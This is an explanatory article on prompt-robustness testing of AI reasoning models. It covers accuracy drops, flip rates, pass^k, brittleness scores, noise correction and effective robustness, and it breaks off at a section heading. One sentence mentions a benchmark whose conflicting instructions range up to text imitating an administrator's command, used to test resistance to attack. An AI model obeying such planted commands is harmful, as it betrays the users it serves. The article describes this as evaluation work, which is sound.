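# Testing Whether the Gains of AI Reasoning Models Survive Changes in the Prompt

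## What would it mean for a reasoning gain to survive a change of prompt?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Such models score higher than their predecessors on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark usually poses each question in a single wording, but people make typing errors, phrase the same request in many ways and paste in irrelevant text. Researchers who study robustness imitate this variation by making controlled changes to benchmark prompts, called perturbations, and then compare accuracy before and after.

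Testing reasoning models this way can show whether the advantage of reasoning remains when the prompts change, and whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to the change. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

### How a reasoning model spends computation on an answer

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reasoning model generates many of them before its reply. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the company's models may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem's complexity. Users pay for these tokens but do not see them. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term test-time scaling to methods that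 increase this compute by a controllable amount while keeping the model's parameters frozen. Frozen parameters are useful to experimenters because the same trained model can then answer with either less or more compute.

A model can spend the extra compute in two main ways. It can write one longer chain of reasoning, in which later steps build on earlier ones and sometimes correct them. Or it can answer the same question several times, with some randomness in each attempt, and a program then picks the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the voting method. In one example from the paper, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far apart the stops are. The most likely chain from PaLM-540B, a Google model, subtracted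 20 from 60 and ended at 40. Two other sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes, so a vote among the three gives 25. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 chains raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Whether sequential revision or parallel sampling works better seems to depend on the task. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied competition maths and found that easier questions tended to gain more from revising one answer in sequence, while harder ones needed several independent attempts or a search. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two methods at the same token budget on five open models and three benchmarks, and sequential refinement beat parallel voting in 95.6% of the configurations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied tasks with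 many successive steps and found that voting with matched tokens gave only a marginal improvement and fell far short of a written-out chain of reasoning.

Voting across chains and reasoning at length fail in different ways, so a robustness result for one may not hold for the other. Voting removes mistakes that vary from chain to chain. But if a misleading sentence in the prompt leads most chains to the same mistake, the vote selects that mistake. Niu and colleagues list such confident majority errors among the known failures of voting. A model reasoning in a long chain can go back and reread the question, but an early mistake can also carry through the rest of the chain.

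Most commercial reasoning models let the user choose how much they reason, a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though the available range differs by model. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, describes the company's version as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so at a low level the model still reasons about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than it would at a high level.

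### Distribution shift and the three kinds of prompt change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or tune a model and the data it is later given. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) call a model robust if its performance stays consistent across such a shift. They studied natural shifts, such as from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about Amazon reviews. Perturbing a prompt creates a synthetic shift, because the researcher edits an existing question. Nearly everything else stays the same, so a change in accuracy is easier to explain, but Awadalla and colleagues consider natural shifts more representative of the data models are given in use. Outsiders rarely know what data current commercial models were trained on, so they treat a benchmark's published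 wording as the familiar case without being able to check that it is.

Prompt changes fall into three kinds. An original question might be "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 18.

| Kind of change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new form | A bakr fills 4 trays with 12 rolls eech and sels 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 18 |
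| Changed problem | A baker fills 5 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 40 |
| Added context | A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. Her oven is 6 years old. How many rolls are left? | 18 |

Typing errors, rewording and new layouts keep the meaning of a prompt, so a stable model should give the same answer as before. However, a paraphrase that accidentally alters the question will make a correct answer look wrong. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded 100 grade-school problems into 4,473 tests and admitted a reworded or misspelled version only if a language model confirmed that the new text still entailed the old. Layout edits needed no such check because they left every word and number in place.

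Changing the problem itself tests instead whether a model has learned how to do the sum or has only memorised "18". A model that has learned the method should manage 5 trays of 14 as well as 4 trays of 12. But the new problem may also be harder, in which case a fall in accuracy mixes difficulty with sensitivity to the prompt. Researchers can also make the problem unanswerable, for example by leaving out the number of trays. Golsefid includes a family of unanswerable questions, for which the right response is to refuse or to point out what is wrong with the question.

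Added context can be padding, a distractor (unneeded text that may mislead, like the age of the oven), or an instruction that conflicts with the task. Golsefid grades the conflicting instructions from mild suggestions to text that imitates an administrator's command. Instructions near the command end of the scale test resistance to attack, which is a separate subject from accuracy on ordinary questions.

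### The four-cell comparison

To learn what reasoning contributes, a researcher needs to measure accuracy with little reasoning and with much reasoning, on both the original and the changed prompts. Suppose the four results, in percent, are as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Original prompts | Changed prompts | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Much reasoning | 80 | 70 | 10 |
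| Reasoning gain | 20 | 20 | |

The reasoning gain, meaning accuracy with much reasoning minus accuracy with little, is 20 points on both the original and the changed prompts, so it survives in full. But changing the prompt lowers accuracy by 10 points at either level of reasoning. More reasoning therefore makes the model more accurate on both sets of prompts without making it less sensitive to the change.

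If the score with much reasoning on changed prompts rises from 70 to 76, the drop with much reasoning shrinks from 10 points to 4, and the gain on changed prompts grows from 20 to 26. Whatever the four scores are, the gain on changed prompts minus the gain on original prompts equals the drop with little reasoning minus the drop with much. Reasoning therefore reduces the drop, measured in points, exactly when the gain is larger on the changed prompts than on the original ones. The gain survives as long as some of it remains on the changed prompts, even if it is smaller there.

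If the same cell is 62, reasoning is still worth 12 points on the changed prompts, and anyone choosing a setting for messy real-world input should choose the higher one. But the drop is now 18 points instead of 10. Reasoning has made the model more accurate and more sensitive at once. (All of this counts in percentage points. As a share of starting accuracy, a loss of 10 from 80 is smaller than a loss of 10 from 60, so the choice of measure can alter the verdict.)

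*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of prompt sensitivity, offers a reason one might expect the 76: by writing out its steps, a model can extract and represent the content of a damaged prompt more faithfully. This only works if the steps stay sound, and perturbations can corrupt them too. A model that misreads the question may reason at length and still reach the wrong answer, so it isn't obvious in advance whether writing out the steps will help.

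On some tasks, there is no gain to carry over. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) documents cases where more reasoning lowered performance on questions that depend on recalling facts. If the top and middle rows of the table start out equal, there is no gain whose survival can be tested, though one can still ask about the drop.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in all four cells. They gave LaMDA-137B, another Google model, a prompt with worked examples, and then a faulty version in which random numbers replaced the figures in the reasoning steps, producing errors such as 7 + 6 = 5. With a single chain, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% on the correct prompt to 14.9% on the faulty one. With a vote over 40 chains, it fell from 27.7% to 23.4%. The gain from extra compute was 10.6 points on the correct prompt and 8.5 on the faulty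 one, so most of it survived. Wang and colleagues present this as improved robustness, which is fair in the sense that voting on the faulty prompt beat a single chain on the correct one. But the faulty prompt lowered accuracy by 2.2 points with one chain and 4.3 with voting, so the results don't show that voting made the model less sensitive to the prompt. A difference of about two points on one model is also too little evidence to conclude that voting made it more sensitive.

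### Why a drop on a reasoning model alone is not enough

Suppose a study tests only a reasoning model and reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 70% when the prompt changed. These figures fill only the "much reasoning" row, and whether the gain survived depends on the same model's accuracy with little reasoning. If that fell from 60% to 50%, the gain is intact and reasoning gave no protection. If it fell from 60% to 35%, reasoning protected the model a good deal. If it fell from 72% to 70%, the whole gain has vanished and reasoning has made the model more fragile.

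Comparing a reasoning model with other models only partly isolates the effect of reasoning. Golsefid compared o4-mini, a reasoning model, with gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and the small open model phi4-mini. The results are informative about those four models, but the models differ in size, training data and much else, so we can't tell how much of a difference between o4-mini and gpt-4o-mini comes from reasoning. Running one model at two levels of reasoning effort is a cleaner test.

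Even this has become harder to do strictly. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none", and users of Claude Opus 5.5 cannot switch its reasoning off at any effort level. On such models, the "little reasoning" row means low effort, which may still involve a fair amount of reasoning. If additional reasoning helps, the measured gain therefore understates the full effect of reasoning. Effort levels also differ between models. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of reasoning as on Claude Sonnet 5.

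The prompt can also influence how much a model reasons. Anthropic's guide *Steering thinking* explains that Claude models adjust their reasoning to each request, may skip it for simple questions at medium effort or below, and respond to phrases in the prompt that encourage or discourage it. A change of prompt could therefore change the amount of reasoning even when the effort setting stays fixed. For example, an extra sentence might make an easy sum look complicated and trigger a longer chain of reasoning. That is part of the effect if the test is meant to measure how the product behaves, but a confounder if it is meant to isolate what reasoning does. The remedy for the confounder is to record the number of reasoning tokens in each cell, which OpenAI returns with every response.

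### History: robustness tests before reasoning models

Robustness testing is older than reasoning models, and most of its methods come from work on systems that are now obsolete. Golsefid traces the approach to CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. It included invariance tests, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. In 2022 Liang and colleagues made robustness one of the seven metrics in HELM, a broad comparison of language models.

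The same year, Awadalla and colleagues tested over 350 question-answering models on 16 datasets. Most lost accuracy under distribution shift, and a model that did better on the reference dataset usually did better on the others by a predictable amount. But the best model fine-tuned on the reference dataset beat the best model working only from examples in its prompt by more than 10 points there, and did about equally well on the other datasets. A test of reasoning models has to rule out the possibility that their gains disappear in the same way.

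Researchers then turned to prompts. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing only the format of a prompt could shift accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points. School maths became the most popular subject for these tests because its answers are easy to check and its problems are easy to rewrite. In 2023, Shi and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems (GSM-IC). In 2024, Li and colleagues applied eight types of perturbation to the problems (GSM-Plus), and Mirzadeh and colleagues regenerated them from templates (GSM-Symbolic). Golsefid criticises most studies of this kind for applying one or a few types of change at a single strength and reporting a single accuracy drop, which fills one row of the four-cell comparison.

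## Which measures of robustness are used, and what does each one hide?

The same test results can look stable or unstable depending on how a researcher summarises them. In the invented example below, a model answers four questions, each asked in four versions with the same correct answer. A 1 means a correct reply and a 0 means a wrong one.

| Question | Original | Typos | New layout | Reworded | Share correct |
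|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 56.25% |

### Accuracy drops, flips and rankings

Most studies report an accuracy drop, either in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy:

absolute drop = original accuracy − changed accuracy

relative drop = absolute drop / original accuracy

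With typos, the absolute and relative drops are both zero. Average accuracy over the three changed versions is 58.3%, so the absolute drop is −8.3 points and the relative drop is −16.7%, meaning that accuracy rose. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the changes do no harm.

But the typos changed half the results. Question B went from right to wrong and question C from wrong to right. A flip rate counts both kinds of change, while the accuracy drop subtracts one from the other:

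flip rate = share going from right to wrong + share going from wrong to right

absolute drop = share going from right to wrong − share going from wrong to right

The flip rate with typos is 25% + 25% = 50%, and the drop is 25% − 25% = 0. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found this kind of cancellation in current models when irrelevant text preceded the question. Reporting the two kinds of flip separately is best, because a user who relied on the answer to question B gains nothing when the model starts answering question C correctly.

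Flips in correctness miss one kind of instability. Question D is wrong in all four versions, so it never flips, but the model might have given the same wrong answer four times or four different wrong answers. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measures agreement between answers instead:

consistency of a question = number of versions that receive the most common answer / number of versions

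Question D scores 1 if the model repeats the same wrong answer and 0.25 if it gives four different wrong answers. A consistency of 1 therefore doesn't mean the model is right. The measure suits questions about opinions or beliefs, which have no correct answer.

Averages over several prompt changes can also conceal one very damaging change, so some studies report the worst case:

worst-case drop = original accuracy − lowest accuracy on any changed version

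range = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

The worst-case drop in the example is 0 and the range is 25 points. *Brittlebench* reports both for each group of perturbations, and cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who argue that worst-case performance is more informative than the average because it gives a lower bound on a model's capability. However, testing more versions can lower the worst-case score but can't raise it. *Brittlebench* has six kinds of word-level change and three kinds of padding, so the word-level group has more chances to produce a low score, even if no single word-level change is more harmful than padding.

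A leaderboard user may care less about a model's score than about its place among rivals. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of n models before and after a change, where d is the number of places by which a model moves:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d² over all models) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose the example model is on a leaderboard with five others, and one rival scores 60% on every version. The example model ranks one place below this rival on the original prompts and one place above it on the reworded prompts. If no other model changes rank, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The correlation would also be 0.94 if the two models had been a tenth of a point apart and had swapped places by chance. If every model lost 30 points, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1.

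### Right every time, or right at least once

The worst-case drop is based on the one version that lowers the score on the whole benchmark the most. One can also take the worst version of each question separately. The example model then scores 25%, because question A is the only one it answers correctly in all four versions. With the best version of each question, it scores 75%.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, call the stricter measure reliable@k:

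reliable@k = share of test cases in which the model succeeds on all k related prompts

Each of the test's 541 instructions has ten related prompts. For example, one instruction asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Its related prompts include a rewording, a version with an extra request about paragraph spacing, and a version that asks for around 450 words. The last one changes the task, so a model may fail it for reasons other than sensitivity to wording.

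Two older measures, pass@k and pass^k, repeat the same prompt instead of changing it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate them, a researcher runs each question n times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and averaging over all questions:

pass@k = average of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

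pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*WRIT* (2026), a study of agents that talk with users, gives the pass^k formula in this form. Suppose the four results for question B came from four runs of a single prompt. Both runs are correct in three of the six possible pairs, so question B contributes 3/6 to pass^2. Question C contributes 1/6, A contributes 1 and D contributes 0. Averaging the four gives a pass^2 of about 42%. The same calculation for pass@2 gives about 71%.

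Pass@k and pass^k can give very different results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks (pass@20) but all 20 times on only 17.60% (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on pass^20. Pass@k is suitable when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k is the better fit if every attempt has consequences. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) argues that metrics of this family often leave out statistical uncertainty, which is considerable when k is close to the number of runs.

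There is a tempting shortcut. If every attempt has the same independent chance R of success, then

pass^k = R^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − R)^k

The average success rate in the example is 0.5625. If successes were independent, the model would be right in all four versions 10% of the time and in at least one 96% of the time. The actual figures are 25% and 75%, because the questions differ in difficulty and successes cluster on the easier ones. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a condition, such as a common prompt template, pass^k is at least R^k and usually higher. So pass^k measured with one template can overstate a model's reliability for users who each write their own prompt.

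Comparing pass^k with reliable@k helps separate random variation from the effect of the prompt. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 90%, a pass^10 of 85% and a reliable@10 of 70%. Repeating the same prompt ten times lowers the score by 5 points, and using ten different prompts lowers it by another 15. If some of those prompts change the task, as they do in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the 15-point drop is not purely an effect of wording.

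The study's headline result, a decline of up to 61.8%, is a relative drop from accuracy on single prompts to success on all ten related prompts, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary drop in accuracy. A model that failed at random on 2% of prompts, regardless of wording, would pass all ten only 82% of the time, a relative drop of 17%. GPT-5, the most reliable model in the study, had a drop of 18.3%.

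### Splitting the variance

Reliable@k treats a question with nine successes out of ten the same as a question with none. The brittleness score in *Brittlebench* uses all the results. It divides the total variance of correctness into variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and variance within questions, which arises because their prompts change.

Let Y be 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. Let pᵢ be the share of versions in which the model answers question i correctly, and let m be the average of all the pᵢ. For a variable that is only ever 0 or 1, the variance is the share of ones times the share of zeros:

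Var(Y) = m(1 − m)

variance within questions = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

variance between questions = average of (pᵢ − m)²

The two parts add up to the total, by the law of total variance. The within part equals m minus the average of pᵢ², and the between part equals the average of pᵢ² minus m². The average of pᵢ² cancels in their sum, leaving m − m², which is m(1 − m).

In the example, m is 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The parts are as follows.

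| Question | pᵢ | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | (pᵢ − m)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.191 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.316 |
| Average | 0.5625 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

The brittleness score is the share of the variance that lies within questions:

brittleness score = variance within questions / Var(Y) = 0.109 / 0.246 = 0.44

For two randomly chosen versions of question i, possibly the same one, the chance that one result is right and the other wrong is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance within questions is half the average of this chance across questions. Like the flip rate, it counts harmful and helpful changes alike.

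Dividing by the total makes the score depend on which questions are in the benchmark. If we remove questions A and D from the example, B and C flip as before, but the score rises from 0.44 to 0.93 because little variance between questions remains. A very accurate model can also get a high brittleness score. Suppose a model answers 99 questions correctly in every version and one more question correctly in half of its versions. The model's accuracy is 99.5% and almost no answers flip, but its brittleness score is 0.50, higher than the example model's. *Brittlebench* reports that perturbations account for up to half of a model's performance variance, but a reader also needs the total variance to know how many answers changed.

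To score a model across several benchmarks, *Brittlebench* divides the sum of the within parts by the sum of the totals. Benchmarks on which the model scores near 50% therefore count for more, because m(1 − m) is largest there.

### Separating prompt effects from sampling noise

Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a correct reply on one run and a wrong one on the next. Question C's results were 0, 1, 0 and 1. The typos and the rewording may have helped the model, or it may answer question C correctly half the time whatever the wording. We can't tell which from one run of each version, because both explanations can produce the same four results.

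With repeated runs, a researcher can split the variance into three parts instead of two:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + variance between prompts for the same question + average variance between runs of the same prompt

If the model's true chance of success were 75% on every version of question B and 50% on every version of C, the middle part would be zero and the whole 0.109 would be sampling noise. Because *Brittlebench* ran each question only once per prompt, it describes its prompt component as an upper bound. It assumed that its nearly deterministic settings left little variation between runs. Sampling noise can also inflate flip rates and worst-case drops measured from single runs.

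Zhang and colleagues ran each question many times so that they could estimate this noise. They asked each question 20 times on its own, and twice after each of ten passages of irrelevant text, which gives 20 replies with context as well. For each question i, they then calculated the average change in its success rate:

Δᵢ = average success rate with context − success rate without context

Instability is the average size of this change, whether it helps or hurts:

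Instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

Worst-tail Degradation is the average fall among the worst-affected K% of questions, with K set to 10 in their study:

Worst-tail Degradation = −(average of Δᵢ over the K% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

We apply these formulas to the example with the original version as the baseline and the other three as the changed conditions. Question B goes from 1 to 2/3, so its Δ is −1/3. Question C goes from 0 to 2/3, a Δ of +2/3. Questions A and D do not change. The average of the four values is +0.083, the same rise of 8.3 points as before, but Instability is 0.25. The worst quarter of the questions is question B, so with K set to 25, Worst-tail Degradation is 0.33.

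Δᵢ is an average over contexts, so opposite effects on a single question can still cancel. If a model answers a question correctly half the time without a passage, always after five of the passages and never after the other five, Δᵢ for that question is zero. Instability detects cancellation between questions but not between contexts for the same question.

Both measures come out above zero even when context has no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in every condition. In 20 replies without context and 20 with it, the two success rates will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average, by chance alone. Taking absolute values makes these chance differences look like instability. Worst-tail Degradation also selects the questions with the largest falls, some of which are due to chance.

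Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of this effect, the noise floor, with a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from data already in hand. They take only the replies without context. From the 20 replies to each question they draw a mock baseline and ten mock context groups, so that any difference between them must be chance. They calculate both measures on these mock results, repeat the procedure 1,000 times and average. Then they subtract:

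adjusted measure = observed measure − noise floor

The correction can be large. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-5.5 had an observed Instability of 4.6% and a noise floor of 2.2%, which leaves 2.4%. Its Worst-tail Degradation fell from 20.6% to 10.0% after the correction, so about half of the apparent damage was noise. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b had an observed Instability of 6.6% and a noise floor of 5.3%. The correction would not work on the four-question example, which has only one reply per version, because drawing repeatedly from a single reply always gives the same result.

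Zhang and colleagues warn that subtracting the floor gives a biased estimate of the effect of context. One likely reason is that noise inflates small changes more than large ones. If the true fall in a question's success rate is 80 points, chance differences are about as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it, so subtracting the full floor removes too much.

They also checked Worst-tail Degradation by splitting the replies in two, using one half to pick the worst-affected questions and the other to measure the fall. A question picked only because of bad luck in the first half should look normal in the second. The fall was 12.0% for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro (10.0% with the bootstrap) and 51.8% for Mistral-Large-3 (47.3% with the bootstrap). The methods agree well enough to show that selection alone does not explain the falls. But the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 5.8%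 to 18.4%, so small differences between models on this measure mean little.

More runs do not make up for too few questions. The example has sixteen results, but results for the same question tend to be similar, so they are not sixteen independent observations. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* therefore uses a statistical model designed for grouped data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its results.

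### Floor and ceiling effects

A model that gets almost everything wrong has little accuracy to lose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1 had an adjusted Instability of only 1.0%, but its accuracy without context was 3.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this apparent stability to a floor effect. On four-option multiple-choice questions, guessing gives 25%, so a model that starts at 30% can lose only about 5 points before it does no better than chance.

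When a model's accuracy is near 100%, it has little room to improve, and a given disturbance also lowers it by fewer percentage points. Suppose a prompt change cuts two models' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a third. A model at 50% accuracy has odds of 1, which fall to 0.67, so its accuracy drops 10 points, to 40%. A model at 95% has odds of 19, which fall to 12.7, so its accuracy drops only 2.3 points, to 92.7%.

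More reasoning usually moves a model's accuracy towards the ceiling, so a smaller drop at high effort may only reflect the higher starting accuracy. Researchers can repeat the analysis on the log-odds (logit) scale, as Zhang and colleagues did when they studied which questions change most. They can also choose questions on which the model scores in the middle range both with and without reasoning.

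### Effective robustness

Effective robustness accounts for a model's original accuracy by comparing its accuracy after a shift with the accuracy predicted from its original score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) motivate the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two hypothetical models. The first falls from 80% to 75% and the second from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5, and Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

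Their definition is

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − predicted accuracy after the shift

The prediction comes from a trend across many ordinary models. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 standard image classifiers, and found that it was close to a straight line on the logit scale:

logit(predicted accuracy after the shift) = a × logit(original accuracy) + b

Here logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x), and a and b are estimated from the baseline models. A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero.

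For reasoning models, this measure and a simple drop can lead to different conclusions. In the four-cell comparison, accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with little reasoning and from 80% to 70% with much reasoning. Suppose that the prompt change cuts ordinary models' odds of success by a third (a = 1 and b = −0.41). The trend then predicts a fall from 60% to 50%, which matches the observed result, and from 80% to 72.7%, which is a smaller fall than the one observed.

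| Measure | Little reasoning | Much reasoning | Verdict on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 10 points | No difference |
| Relative drop | 16.7% | 12.5% | Less sensitive |
| Effective robustness | 0 | −2.7 points | More sensitive |

All three calculations are correct, but they compare the final 70% with different expectations of how much accuracy a model that starts at 80% should lose. Researchers who report only one of them are choosing the expectation for the reader, so they should also publish all four accuracies.

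Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, for anything meant to make a model more robust:

relative robustness = accuracy after the shift with the intervention − accuracy after the shift without it

If the intervention is more reasoning, this is the reasoning gain on the changed prompts, which is 20 points in the table. They argue that a useful intervention should score above zero on both measures, since a method could lower accuracy everywhere and still leave a model above the trend. They found an example among image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. On a test that used neighbouring video frames, these classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among classifiers built on ResNet50, a common design, the training lowered accuracy after the shift by an average of 8.5 points.

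A model's effective robustness depends on which models set the trend. Awadalla and colleagues drew theirs through fully fine-tuned question-answering models, so those models have an effective robustness of about zero by construction, and models working from examples in the prompt appear robust by comparison. If the trend were drawn through the latter group, the fine-tuned models would appear fragile. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the measure also depends on the single test set that supplies the original accuracy, which may be familiar to some models and new to others if they learned from different data. The measure also needs many models, and a study of four or five can't estimate a trend with any confidence.

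### Reasoning tokens and composite scores

A model may keep its accuracy on a damaged prompt only by reasoning for longer. The simplest measure of this cost is

extra reasoning tokens = average reasoning tokens on changed prompts − average on original prompts

If the example model used 400 tokens per question on the original prompts and 600 on the ones with typos, its accuracy would still be 50% on both, but the typos would have made its reasoning 50% longer. Token counts can also fall. At high effort on MMLU-Pro, when Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text, the average for gpt-oss-120b fell from 2,041 reasoning tokens to 1,631 while its accuracy hardly changed, and the average for GPT-5.4 rose from 486 to 536. Token counts should be reported with accuracy because they don't show whether extra steps were useful or whether a shorter chain left something out.

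Some researchers merge several measures into one composite score. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, with shuffled words, distractors, rephrasing, added noise and a combination of these. Their score is

robustness = 0.3 × (1 − drop in exact match) + 0.3 × (1 − drop in reasoning match) + 0.2 × semantic similarity + 0.2 × reasoning similarity

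Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. Reasoning match compares the model's steps with reference steps, and the two similarity scores compare its output before and after the prompt is changed. The composite score was between 0.73 and 0.74 for every perturbation, which looks like moderate and very even robustness.

The composite score hides low accuracy and low semantic similarity. Exact match was only 1.1% on the original questions, so it had little room to fall. Even if a perturbation had made every correct answer wrong, the composite would have dropped by only 0.3 × 0.011, or about 0.003. The terms for exact match and reasoning match together add 0.6 for any model whose scores do not change, even if it answers every question wrongly. Semantic similarity was low throughout, at 0.34 to 0.37, and Sahoo and colleagues point out that the steady composite goes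 together with poor semantic consistency.

The weights also create a problem by letting a gain in one quality offset a loss in another. Under this formula, a 20-point drop in exact match lowers the composite by 0.06, and a 0.3 rise in reasoning similarity fully offsets it. Two models could then have the same composite even though one gives far fewer correct answers after the change.

### Which measure answers which question

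| Question | Measure | Result in the four-question example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much accuracy does the model lose on average? | Absolute drop | −8.3 points, a rise | Flips that cancel out |
| What share of its original accuracy does it lose? | Relative drop | −16.7%, a rise | How many points that share represents |
| How badly can one version lower the score? | Worst-case drop | 0 points | The number of versions tried |
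| How many results change between two versions? | Flip rate | 50% with typos | Sampling noise |
| Does the model keep giving the same answer? | Consistency ratio | Requires the answers themselves | Whether the answer is right |
| Do models change places on a leaderboard? | Rank correlation | Requires several models | The size of the differences |
| Is the model right on every version? | reliable@k | 25% | Near misses, and the effect of a larger k |
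| Does it succeed when the same prompt is repeated? | pass@k and pass^k | Requires repeated runs | Sensitivity to wording |
| How much of the variance lies within questions? | Brittleness score | 0.44 | How many answers changed, and in which direction |
| How far does the success rate on a typical question move? | Instability | 0.25 before noise correction | Opposite effects on the same question |
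| How severe is the damage to the worst-hit questions? | Worst-tail Degradation | 0.33 for the worst quarter, before noise correction | Everything outside the tail |
| Does the model do better than its original accuracy predicts? | Effective robustness | Requires a trend from other models | The choice of baseline models |
| Does the change make reasoning more expensive? | Extra reasoning tokens | Requires token counts | Whether the answers remain correct |

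## Do reasoning models cope with typos, rewording and new formatting?

Changing a prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when the question and its answer stay the same. Current models lose several points of accuracy to typos and odd spacing, and usually much less to fluent rewording. However, most of the large tests used little extended reasoning, so they describe language models in general better than they describe reasoning models.

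### How Brittlebench changes a prompt

*Brittlebench*, built by researchers at Meta and two universities, alters questions from existing benchmarks in fifteen ways, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted stopwords (such as "of" and "to"), merged words, split words, runs of extra spaces, spaces around punctuation |
| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt |
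| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional appeal or explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, or a free rewording |

At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo, which makes the text much messier than occasional typos would. The software does not add typos to equations or mathematical expressions.

The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA. The eight models are GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three open Llama models and three open Qwen3 models. The instructions let every model reason in writing before it gave the letter of its answer.

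The researchers ran GPT-5 in its minimal thinking mode, so its results do not measure how it performs with extended reasoning. It averaged 74.0% on the original questions, while Qwen3-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, averaged 75.7%.

*Brittlebench* counts a perturbation as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to reach it. The researchers focused on four risky changes: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. GPT-5 with medium reasoning checked 100 altered questions for each of these changes on each benchmark, or 2,400 in all. It found crucial information missing or altered in five, a preservation rate of 99.8%. The failures involved words that express logic or quantity. For example, splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" can make a relation between two quantities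 ambiguous.

The human part of the check is less reassuring. Three experts labelled 35 questions for each change and benchmark, and agreed with one another on 89% of their judgements and with GPT-5 on 94%. GPT-5 almost never marked a question as damaged, so most of its disagreements with the experts were probably over questions that the experts considered damaged. If so, a few percent of the altered questions may have been hard for anyone to answer, which is not negligible next to drops of 6 to 9 points.

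### How much accuracy the models lost

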